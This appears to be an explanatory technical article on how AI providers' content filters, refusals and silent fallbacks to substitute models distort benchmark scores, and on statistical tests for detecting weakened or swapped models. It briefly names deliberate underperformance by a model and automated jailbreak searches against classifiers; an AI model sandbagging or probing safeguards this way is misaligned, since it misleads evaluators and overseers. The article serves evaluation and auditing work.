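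According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, Azure can annotate a response with a risk category and a severity level, and customers can keep these annotations on even for filters they have set not to block. The categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so the annotations wouldn't explain a block on a virology question.

Claude models on Google Cloud can return blocks in two formats, because Google's image filter is separate from Anthropic's own safeguards. Google Cloud's documentation spells the block reason `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` in one example and `PROHIBTED_CONTENT` in another. The second is probably a typo, but a test harness would be safer checking for any block reason than for the exact word.

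### Successful responses without answers

People who run software usually monitor it by counting HTTP errors. An evaluator who does this during a test on Anthropic's API could see an error rate of zero while the filters block a third of the questions, because every block returns status 200. Anthropic warns developers about this and advises them to log refusals separately from errors.

Batches, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, have the same problem. Anthropic marks a blocked request as `succeeded`, so a batch of 1,000 questions with 300 blocks would finish with 1,000 successes and no errors.

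Blocks that arrive as errors can distort a score in the other direction. A harness may treat an error as a network fault, retry the request a few times and then drop the question. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the filter blocks 20 of them, and the model answers 64 of the other 80 correctly. With the same model and filter, the harness reports 64% if the blocks arrive as successful responses and it marks them wrong, but 80% (64 out of 80) if they arrive as errors and it drops them.

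Automatic retries can also put an organisation's access at risk. OpenAI can cut off access to GPT-5 over high-risk requests, usually seven days after a warning, and a harness that sends every blocked biology question five times adds to those requests. OpenAI also tells developers not to automatically retry a workflow blocked by the agent monitor.

Some checks delay an answer and may then block it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a request on these subjects may take longer than usual while an extra check runs, and that OpenAI may then withhold the content. A harness with a short time limit could log a timeout during the check, even for an answer that OpenAI would have let through. Interventions that leave no signal are harder to find and need other methods.

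### Cut-off answers

A block partway through an answer can be more misleading than an empty response, because the scorer has some text to grade. In the multiple-choice question about a virus's enzyme, for example, the model might write "This virus has an RNA genome, which rules out A and C. The enzyme must be" before the filter stops it. A scorer that takes the last option mentioned as the answer would pick C and mark it wrong, although the model had ruled C out. A scorer could also pick the right letter by luck. In a programming test, half a program would fail to run.

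Whether a blocked answer contains any text depends partly on streaming, which sends the answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. On Azure, a streamed answer includes everything sent before the block. Without streaming, Microsoft usually returns no text for a blocked answer, though longer ones occasionally come back in part. So an evaluator who turns streaming on could see fewer blank answers and more fragments, even though the filter is the same.

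A harness can also lose the signal when it streams responses. Anthropic leaves the stop reason empty when a stream begins and supplies it in a later message. If the harness saves the text but not that message, the log doesn't show whether an answer was blocked or just ended badly.

Length limits also cut responses short. Anthropic's API gives the stop reason `max_tokens` when an answer reaches the customer's limit, and a different one when the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In OpenAI's Responses API, an incomplete response has the reason `max_output_tokens` for a length limit and `content_filter` for a block. An evaluator can fix a `max_output_tokens` cutoff, but not a block, by raising the limit.

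An empty answer doesn't prove a block either. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens without writing anything, typically after receiving a tool result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Responses API* (2026), reports that some models used their whole token allowance on internal reasoning and returned no visible answer. On Azure, an `incomplete` status may not mean a block. One user had turned the filters off but still got "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." with this status. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, thought the model itself had probably declined. This is only a forum reply, but the text does look like a model refusal.

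Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text, but an evaluator has a reason to keep it in the log because it shows how far the model got. The evaluator should still record the question as blocked, even if the fragment contains an answer letter.

In longer tasks, one block can lead to several more. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue if a program continues the conversation without removing the part that triggered the block. An agent that is blocked on its twelfth turn and retries five times without removing that part would produce six refusals on one task. An agent that delegates work to other copies of the model can also get several refusals in a single turn. Counting refused responses would exaggerate how much of the benchmark the filter affected, so it is better to count the tasks with at least one block.

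### What Inspect does with a refusal

UK AISI's Inspect harness changes Anthropic's stop reason `refusal` to its own label, `content_filter`, and saves the policy category and explanation with it. By default, it then passes the question on for scoring as usual. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the question will typically get a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

The block is therefore visible in the log but not in the final accuracy figure. An evaluator who finds a surprisingly low biology score can count the saved responses labelled `content_filter` without running the test again, but readers who have only the published score can't.

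Inspect also has a `fail_on_refusal` option, which makes a blocked question end in an error instead of a zero. The error message starts with "Model refusal" and includes the category. By default, Inspect stops the whole test when any question ends in an error, so using this option alone stops the test at the first block. To record the failures and keep going, the evaluator has to change that default as well.

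For agents, the number of retries also affects the block rate. Inspect's `react` agent doesn't retry after a refusal unless the evaluator tells it to, while its `deepagent` retries up to three times by default. According to Anthropic, resending a blocked request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. The model may still write something different the second time and avoid the block. Suppose the filter blocks half of all attempts at one step and each attempt is independent. Without retries, the agent fails at that step 50% of the time. With three retries, it fails only if the filter blocks all four attempts, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Real attempts are probably much less independent, so retries would help less. Even so, two agents in the same harness could have different block rates under the same filter.

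Some tests use a second model, the grader, to decide whether each answer is correct. The grader may have its own filters, so a correct answer about a dangerous pathogen could get past the tested model's filter and then trigger the grader's. UK AISI lets evaluators set the refusal option separately for each model, so they can stop the test when the tested model refuses but continue when the grader does. They still need to check the questions the grader refused, because those have no valid grade.

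The option can miss refusals. Evaluators can connect other agent software to Inspect, and some of that software catches every error it receives and keeps running. If it runs in the same process as Inspect, it can catch the refusal error too, and the question is then processed as if there had been no refusal. Agent software that runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, can't hide a refusal this way.

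### Sorting the outcomes

A harness can sort most responses by checking them in a fixed order:

1. If there is an error whose code names a safety policy or content filter, record a block. For any other error, including a timeout, record a *transport error*, meaning that the request or the answer failed for a technical reason.
2. If the response succeeded but its stop reason or block reason names a filter, record a block and don't grade the text.
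3. If the answer ended at a length limit, record it as cut short by the limit.
4. If the scorer can't find an answer in the required format, read the text. Record a model refusal if the model declined and an *invalid answer* otherwise.
5. Compare whatever is left with the answer key and record it as right or wrong.

The order matters because a fragment from a blocked answer can pass for a valid answer if the scorer reaches it first.

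Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, came close to this scheme. The paper is a single-author preprint from September about a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in fictional documents, such as shipping invoices and logbook notes. The model has to work out the facts that the documents imply and then choose the action that their rules require. One sample puzzle is about whose name goes with which crate. Eisner gave 600 puzzles to each of 25 models and counted filtered, transport, invalid and answered records separately. These are the counts for six of the models:

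| Model | Filtered | Transport | Invalid | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 1 | 1 | 393 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0 | 35 | 424 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0 | 16 | 445 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 157 | 0 | 443 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 50 | 0 | 550 |

The answered column includes the invalid responses. For Opus 5, the filtered, transport and answered records already add up to 600, the number of puzzles, so the 35 invalid responses must be among the 424 answered, leaving 389 valid answers. A control program that only copied the story back confirms this, since Eisner lists all 600 of its responses as both answered and invalid. For three models not shown here, the filtered, transport and answered records add up to one to three fewer than 600. The gaps match the number of times those models apparently ran out of thinking budget before answering.

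The filter blocked Fable 5.1 on all but 14 of the 600 puzzles. On those 14, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the facts a model found with the share of its stated facts that were right. The main leaderboard still ranks it last, with an F1 of 0.023 averaged over all 600 puzzles. Eisner describes the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds and claims not to rank them as zeros, but this average counts each blocked puzzle as a zero.

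The 14 results are good evidence that the filter caused the low score, but weaker evidence of how Fable 5.1 would do on the other 586 puzzles, because the 14 that got through the filter are not a random sample. Eisner does note that several of them were among the hardest.

The way a puzzle was written also made a large difference. Eisner presented the puzzles in three forms: documents with a stated question, documents with no question, and direct statements of the underlying logic, which Eisner calls formal puzzles. Opus 5 refused all 120 formal puzzles. If those were all filter blocks, the other 56 blocks fell on the 480 document puzzles, a rate of about 12%. Each formal puzzle had the same underlying logic as a set of document puzzles, so the filter can't have been responding to the problem's difficulty or the skill needed to solve it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles in the same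 harness, so the harness alone didn't cause the blocks.

Puzzles about crates and tide tables are an odd thing for a safety filter to block. Anthropic's category field might have explained the blocks, but the preprint doesn't report the categories. The filter may have misclassified some of the prompts as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, though nothing published confirms that.

Transport errors also affected the results. GPT-6 Astra had no blocks, but 50 of its attempts failed for technical reasons. Its F1 over all 600 puzzles was 0.906, behind GPT-6 Sol's 0.966. If the 50 failures counted as zeros, Astra averaged about 0.99 on the puzzles it answered, which would put it ahead of Sol. That average probably overstates Astra's ability, because the failures were concentrated among the hardest puzzles. For the same reason, failed connections may explain some of the drop that Eisner reports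 in Astra's success rate without a stated question, from 0.98 on the easiest puzzles to 0.57 on the hardest.

The preprint doesn't count model refusals separately. A plain-text refusal wouldn't be in the structured format the puzzles require, so the grader would probably count it as an invalid answer, as it did with the copied stories. Some of Opus 5's 35 invalid answers could therefore be refusals, but only the text of those answers would show how many.

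## When another model answers in place of the one being tested

When fallback is turned on and a filter blocks a question, a different model usually returns a complete answer, which the scorer grades like any other. A harness that saves only the text keeps no record of the switch.

### How fallback works in Anthropic's API

An evaluator turns fallback on by adding a `fallbacks` setting to the request. According to Anthropic, the API then works through these steps:

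1. It runs the question on the requested model, say Fable 5.
2. If a classifier blocks the question, it runs the same request on a fallback model. The evaluator can list up to three of these, or write "default" and get the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of block.
3. If the fallback model's own classifiers block the request too, the API tries the next model on the list.
4. It returns a single response, which names the model that answered. If every model declined, the evaluator gets the last model's refusal.

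The listed models must be ones Anthropic permits. According to UK AISI, Opus 4.8 is the only model permitted for Fable 5. Some blocks have no recommended fallback, including blocks on requests for a model to write out its reasoning, so those questions still get no answer under the default setting.

For a benchmark, naming the fallback model is probably better than using Anthropic's default routing. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model, and its recommendations can change, so two tests a month apart could use different substitutes. The evaluator can also give each listed model its own token limit and reasoning settings. These settings are worth reporting because a substitute with a lower token limit may do worse than it would in its own test.

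The setting applies to one request at a time. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers often forget it in the parts of a program that build their own requests, such as retries. In a harness with that mistake, Opus 4.8 would normally answer a blocked question, but a blocked question retried after a network error would get a refusal.

### Finding the model that answered

This is a shortened version of Anthropic's example response, with notes added on the right:

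```
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",                 <- wrote the returned answer
  "content": [
    { "type": "fallback",                     <- marks the switch
      "from": { "model": "claude-fable-5" },
      "to": { "model": "claude-opus-4-8" },
      "trigger": { "category": "cyber" } },
    { "type": "text", "text": "..." }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [                           <- most reliable record
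      { "type": "message",
        "model": "claude-fable-5", "output_tokens": 0 },
      { "type": "fallback_message",
        "model": "claude-opus-4-8", "output_tokens": 264 }
    ]
  }
}
```

The field to rely on is `usage.iterations`, which has an entry for every attempt. An entry of type `fallback_message` means a fallback model ran. Here Fable 5 produced no output before the block, so Opus 4.8 wrote the whole answer.

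The other two signs of a switch are less reliable. Some turns written by a fallback model have no marker in the content. The `model` field is correct in a finished response, but a streamed response can open with Fable 5's name before Opus 4.8 takes over. The evaluator also has to check the stop reason, since a fallback model can run and then refuse.

| What happened | `usage.iterations` | Stop reason |
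|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | No `fallback_message` entry | Normal |
| Filter blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered | `message` for Fable 5, then `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 | Normal |
| API sent a later turn straight to Opus 4.8 | Only `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 | Normal |
| Both models declined | `message` for Fable 5, then `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 | `refusal` |
| Opus 4.8 was unavailable | No `fallback_message` entry | `refusal` |

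UK AISI and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of whether an evaluator can find out why the API switched models. UK AISI writes that the API doesn't report the category of the block once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic's current example includes the category in a field called `trigger`. The example that Bricken and colleagues published in June doesn't have this field, so Anthropic probably added it later.

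The main token count in a response covers only the attempt that produced the answer. An evaluator comparing models' token use on a task should add up the separate entries instead, or the total will omit the tokens Fable 5 used before a block.

### Switches in the middle of an answer

Suppose the filter stops Fable 5 partway through the virus question, after the model has written "This virus has an RNA genome, which rules out A and C." The text that Opus 4.8 then receives depends on whether the evaluator is streaming the answer.

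With streaming, the API keeps the sentence and Opus 4.8 continues from it; otherwise, the API drops the sentence and Opus 4.8 starts again from the question. If Fable 5 was right about A and C and Opus 4.8 could only guess, streaming would raise Opus 4.8's chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%. If Fable 5 was wrong, streaming could lower that chance. The evaluator's score could therefore change with the streaming setting, even if the question, models and filter stay the same.

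A streamed answer contains Fable 5's text up to the marker and Opus 4.8's text after it. Without streaming, the answer contains only Opus 4.8's text. It looks the same as an answer to a question that the filter blocked at the start, except that Fable 5's entry in `usage.iterations` has an output count above zero.

### Later turns in the same conversation

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, provided those requests also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*. The flagged text is still in the conversation, so retrying Fable 5 on every turn would mostly mean paying for more blocks.

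No model declines on these later turns, so they have no marker. If Fable 5 is blocked on turn 10 of a 40-turn task, and Opus 4.8 answers that turn and all the later ones, Opus 4.8 has written 31 of the 40 turns, but an evaluator who searches the text for markers will find only one.

A switch also doesn't always last until the end of the task. Anthropic warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time. An agent that waits two hours for a program to finish could go back to Fable 5, be blocked again and switch again.

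Sticky routing might also affect repeated trials. The API recognises a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its earlier content, and stores the hash for the whole organisation. If an evaluator runs the same question five times in an hour, a later trial could conceivably match the first one and go straight to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say whether this can happen. An evaluator could easily spot it, because the first turn of the later trial would have no entry for Fable 5.

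A similar problem can arise when the evaluator's software handles the retries. Anthropic's developer kit records which model accepted a request and sends follow-up requests to that model. Anthropic intends each conversation to have its own record. If a test harness used one record for a 100-question benchmark and the first block came on question 7, Opus 4.8 would answer that question and the 93 after it, including any that Fable 5 could have answered.

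### When the fallback model is unavailable

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send to each model in a given time. If the customer has reached the limit for the fallback model, or that model is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and returns the original refusal.

An evaluator might send 200 biology questions at once. If the filter blocks 150 of them and Opus 4.8's limit allows only 100, the other 50 blocked questions come back as refusals even though fallback was on. Which 50 depends on timing, so repeating the test could change the score. These refusals have a model name in the `recommended_model` field, so the evaluator can find them and resend those questions later.

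A limit on Fable 5 itself works differently. The API returns an error in that case and doesn't try Opus 4.8.

### What Inspect records

For each model response, UK AISI's Inspect harness records which model the evaluator requested, which model answered and how many requests fell back. It also detects turns that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. Inspect adds up the fallbacks for each *sample* (one attempt at a benchmark item) and shows the total in a `fallbacks` column. Evaluators can filter for totals above zero to find every item that another model answered at least part of.

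The total includes any fallbacks by the model that grades the answers. Inspect lists each pair of requested and answering models separately, so an evaluator can usually tell the grader's fallbacks from the tested model's. If Fable 5 is both the tested model and the grader, both sets of fallbacks will be in the same entry, and the evaluator has to look at the individual responses to separate them.

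A total of five turns answered by another model could mean five out of six or five out of 200, and it doesn't show whether the switch came before or after the difficult part of the task. For long tasks, it would help to publish the share of turns each model wrote and the turn on which the first switch happened.

### Long tasks as joint work

Benchmarks for agents usually grade only the end result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Suppose Fable 5 spends 20 turns finding a bug and planning a repair, then the filter blocks it, and Opus 4.8 takes over the conversation and files and finishes the repair. The tests may pass because Fable 5 had already done the hard part, or fail because Opus 4.8 misunderstood a plan that Fable 5 would have carried out correctly.

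The second model also has less information than the first. The API removes Fable 5's stored reasoning because Opus 4.8 can't read it. Opus 4.8 gets the visible text and the results of earlier commands, but not necessarily the reasons for those commands.

In its June system card, Anthropic reported results for Fable 5 from 445 attempts at 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 93 of those attempts (20.9%), Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a block. Fable 5 with this fallback scored 84.3%, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 88.0% for Mythos 5.

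If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's average on the attempts it finished alone, the mixed attempts must have scored about 70%, which is lower than either model's average on the whole benchmark. The change of model may have lowered the score, or the blocked tasks may have been harder. The estimate is rough, since chance alone could easily move it by 10 points.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, shows a similar pattern. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when tested alone. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which logged each switch as a separate event, so they had to search the logs to separate the two groups. The article also says that about 35% of tasks were refused, which doesn't quite match the combined pass rate.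 That share would give a combined rate of 21%, while a rate of 22.0% would require a share of only about 15%.

Sometimes the substitute accounts for most of a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists results with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, one of the tests in the company's suite, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% (60 tasks), but only 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted tasks with a fallback as failures. Another model therefore did at least part of the work on 32 of the 60 solved tasks.

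### Sub-agents

Some agents split a task among *sub-agents*, each of which has its own conversation with a model. The API applies fallback to each conversation separately, so if the filter blocks one sub-agent, only that sub-agent moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Bricken and colleagues note that Claude Code works the same way.

Suppose a main agent running on Fable 5 asks a sub-agent to summarise research on a protein. The filter blocks the protein work, so Opus 4.8 writes the summary, which the main agent then uses in its final report. The final response names Fable 5 and shows no sign of a fallback. To find the switch, the evaluator needs the records of every request made during the task, which is why Inspect's total for each sample includes sub-agents.

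A sub-agent started by a tool might not fall back to another model at all, because the `fallbacks` setting doesn't carry over to requests that a tool makes while it runs. The sub-agent needs its own setting. Without one, the protein sub-agent would return a refusal, and the main agent would have to write its report without the summary.

### ProgramBench

In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It has no internet access and no tools for decompiling the program. The 200 tasks range from small utilities such as ripgrep to large systems such as SQLite.

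Anthropic's June system card says it doesn't report a separate Fable 5 result because that model's cyber classifiers treat this kind of reconstruction as a blocked activity. For the other two models, Anthropic left out 34 tasks with unreliable tests. On the remaining 166, Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%, with one to five sessions per task.

Other accounts make stronger claims than the system card. A chart in The Batch's article shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. A condensed repost of Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* claims that Fable 5 refused every task, scored zero and still ranked first. A model that scored zero can't rank first unless every other model also scored zero. If Fable 5 did come first, the ranking probably used a score that included Opus 4.8's answers. The system card supports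 the claim about blocking but doesn't mention first place.

With a fallback rate of 100%, a score reported for Fable 5 would actually measure Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's range of scores overlaps with that of Mythos 5, the model without safeguards, so a reader could easily take a score of 85% as evidence that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Fallback may affect ProgramBench less on later models. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 allows some searches for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. But rebuilding a compiled program is a different activity, so the change may not help. The newer Fable 5.2 still uses fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models if the safeguards flag them.

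### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI also documents a fallback for cybersecurity requests in Codex, its coding product. *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. Users don't have to turn this on. According to OpenAI, API request logs include the name of the model that responded, and Codex's command-line version also displays a notice.

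At the time, OpenAI made many of these decisions for whole accounts and planned to move to checks on individual requests. GPT-5.2 might therefore have answered even harmless questions if they followed a series of exploit-writing ones. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through the company's Trusted Access programme.

OpenAI tells API customers that the cyber safeguards for newer models differ between the API and Codex. It doesn't mention a substitute model in its guide to the API's cyber safeguards or in its guide to the biology and chemistry checks. Based on these guides, an evaluator should expect a flagged API request to fail rather than return another model's answer. In Codex, another model might answer the same request, so the evaluator needs to save the name of the responding model with every result.

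## Detecting interventions that the response does not declare

Some interventions leave no sign in the stop reason, the error code or the model name. The API might return a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", as an ordinary answer, or return an empty answer with a normal stop reason. A provider could also deliberately weaken an answer, or return a different model's answer under the requested model's name. Stock refusals and empty answers are easy to find in a log. A weakened or substituted answer looks like any other, so a scorer will count its errors against the requested model.

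### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to weaken some answers without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original wording of the system card on June 10, the day after the launch. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and named three methods:

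- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the provider could switch on for selected requests only.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reprints the full passage and points out that Anthropic's launch post listed the other new classifiers but left this safeguard out. The essay suggests it may have been hidden to hinder automated jailbreak searches, which try many prompts and check which ones get blocked. A slightly worse answer gives attackers, and also evaluators, no clear sign that the safeguard has intervened.

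The policy lasted about a day. On June 10, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on June 11. The revised card describes an ordinary block or a switch to an Opus model, and a later section confirms that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

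The hidden safeguards may have stayed in use briefly after Anthropic dropped the policy, since the visible fallback would roll out "starting this week", according to a copy of the company's announcement in the discussion thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The original card disclosed the policy and ruled out a switch to another model, but some press accounts got these details wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes a quiet switch to a lesser model that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention.

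The API now puts blocks on this subject in their own category, `frontier_llm`. On a later help page, Anthropic describes the checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 as "intended to visibly fall back" to Opus models.

### Repeating the question

The simplest test is to send the same question again. Suppose a model returns empty answers at random on 5% of requests. The chance of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Five in a row would therefore mean that something about the question or the setup is causing them. If the model refuses instead, the evaluator can compare the wording. A filter probably inserted the refusal if it is identical on every attempt and across unrelated questions, while ordinary answers vary from one attempt to the next.

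Repeated responses can also have causes other than a filter. A model with strong refusal training can produce the same sentence every time, especially at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. An empty answer can recur because the model uses up its token limit on hidden reasoning, so a higher limit is worth trying.

Repetition can't reveal a weakened answer if the provider weakens it every time, and on dangerous subjects it can put the account at risk.

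### Timing and token counts

A model needs time to write even a short refusal, so the evaluator can compare the refusal's timing with how long the model takes to write one sentence in reply to a harmless question of similar length. If that usually takes two seconds and the suspicious refusal arrives in 0.3 seconds, the model probably didn't write it. A visible refusal with an output token count of zero would be stronger evidence. LatchBio used timing in a similar way to guess which classifier had stopped its biology tasks.

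A delay can also be a clue. Anthropic notes that when a streamed request falls back before producing any output, the wait for the first data includes the time spent on the declined attempt. An undeclared switch might cause a similar delay.

Server load, network problems and stored prompts also change response times. To reduce their effect, the evaluator can alternate suspicious and harmless questions and compare the median times over many requests. Even a clear difference wouldn't show what the provider did, because an extra safety check can slow down an answer without changing it.

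Input-token counts may reveal that a different model handled the request, because models can split the same text into tokens differently. In Anthropic's example of a declared fallback, the request counts as 535 input tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8. These numbers may only be illustrative, but a real gap of that size would be easy to spot. Prompt modification could also raise the count, if the provider includes the added text. A steering vector adds no tokens and probably almost no time, so token counts and response times would not reveal it.

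### A control model

The next test is to run the same questions in the same harness on a model without the suspected filter, as the anonymous tester of MMLU questions did with Opus 4.8. If only the tested model returns nothing, the questions and the harness are unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be the tested model's refusal training rather than a filter.

The control model may have its own filters. Anthropic has put classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models, including those without Fable 5's extra safeguards. If both models return nothing on a question about a dangerous pathogen, comparing them doesn't show whether a filter intervened.

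To detect weakened answers, the evaluator has to compare scores across subjects. Suppose the tested model beats an older control model by 12 points on web programming and databases but trails it by 3 points on training infrastructure for language models. An intervention limited to training infrastructure would produce this pattern, but so would uneven progress between models or deliberate underperformance by the model itself. The comparison is stronger evidence of an intervention if the unexpectedly low scores occur only in subjects that a published policy covers.

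Public safety classifiers, such as moderation endpoints, poorly predict what a provider's private filter will block. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* compared six public classifiers on 73 biology tasks, and the classifiers often disagreed. One, Shieldstral, gave its highest danger score to a routine request for tools to edit *Salmonella* genomes. Llama Guard 4, which flagged more than half of the legitimate tasks, classified the same request as safe.

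### Matched harmless questions

An evaluator can also pair each sensitive question with a harmless one of the same format and length. For example, a question about how to divide the training of a language model among 512 chips might be paired with one about how to divide a weather simulation among 512 chips.

Suppose the model gets the same result on both questions in 26 of 40 pairs, solves only the harmless question in 12, and solves only the sensitive one in 2. If the subject made no difference, the model would be equally likely to solve either question in each of those 14 pairs. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

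That result would suggest that the subject matters, though the weather questions may just be easier. Running both sets on the control model helps check this, because equal scores would make difficulty a less likely explanation. The test still can't distinguish a filter from a weakness or habit that the model learned in training.

### A second route to the same model

The most direct test is to compare results from the same underlying model through another access route with different safeguards. Anthropic could do this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both scored 85.0%. Fable 5's safeguards therefore made little or no difference to the average score on either test.

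An average can miss interventions on a few questions, though. In a benchmark with 1,000 questions, weakening the answers to three of them would lower the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. Evaluators need to compare the two routes question by question, with several attempts at each.

Most outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5 at launch. Where a second route exists, it may have a different hidden system prompt or default settings, and either could explain a gap in scores. Matching scores don't rule out a filter, since both routes could have the same one.

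### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Asking a model for its name is easy but unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that open models could usually give their family name and developer correctly, but not details such as their size. A system prompt that described a model as Meta's Llama often made it identify itself as Llama.

A better approach is to compare many answers from the API with many answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version of this test for language models. Their main experiments worked like this:

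1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the API and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings and at most 50 tokens per answer.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance *D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*. Here *A* is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, *B* is the same average for the API, and *C* is the average when one answer comes from each.
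5. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the trusted copy. Flag the API if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers from each source match in two positions, so *A* and *B* are both 2. Of the four pairs that combine one answer from each source, two match in one position and two in none, so *C* averages 0.5. The distance is *A* + *B* − 2*C* = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If both sources served the same model, the distance would average zero over many samples.

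By design, the test wrongly flags about 5% of honest APIs. Its median *power*, or probability of catching a real change, was 77.4% when the model had been watermarked or *quantized* (stored with less precise weights to cut computing costs). In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test caught every swap between unrelated models, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. Safety fallbacks may therefore be harder to detect, because the substitute usually comes from the same company. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services and flagged 11 of them.

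The test is much weaker when the provider replaces only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with 20% from its quantized version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an API that served only the full-precision model. Differences in serving software could also cause false alarms. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 queries to various API services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models.

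*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The evaluator runs that model locally and gives each answer the score

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ measures how surprising token *t* is to the claimed model, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Next, the evaluator chooses one temperature for the whole batch that brings the scores as close to zero on average as possible. This absorbs harmless differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. The evaluator then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the API if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

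The method wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services. The table shows its statistical power with 200 requests when the API claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B with default settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
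| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute model, served by different hosts. At 25% replacement, the test almost always detected one and almost always missed the other, so an evaluator can't assume that a given pair of models has a single detection rate. Earlier methods did worse. In separate experiments with short answers, an adapted version of the 2024 test never detected a 10% substitution.

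API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used for Fable 5. For closed models, the trusted answers have to come from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked resellers this way and distinguished one reseller's "GPT-5" from the official model on mathematics and science questions. An evaluator who suspects the official API has no independent copy to compare it with. Answers saved earlier could reveal a change since then, but not an intervention that was there from the start.

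A switch partway through a conversation is also hard to detect, because the substitute can pick up the first model's style from the earlier text. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a reseller could hide a switch by making it later in the conversation and keeping the claimed model's text in the history. The paper's test compares answers that follow the same history, which requires extra calls to the official model. It caught 81% of switches between closed models, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

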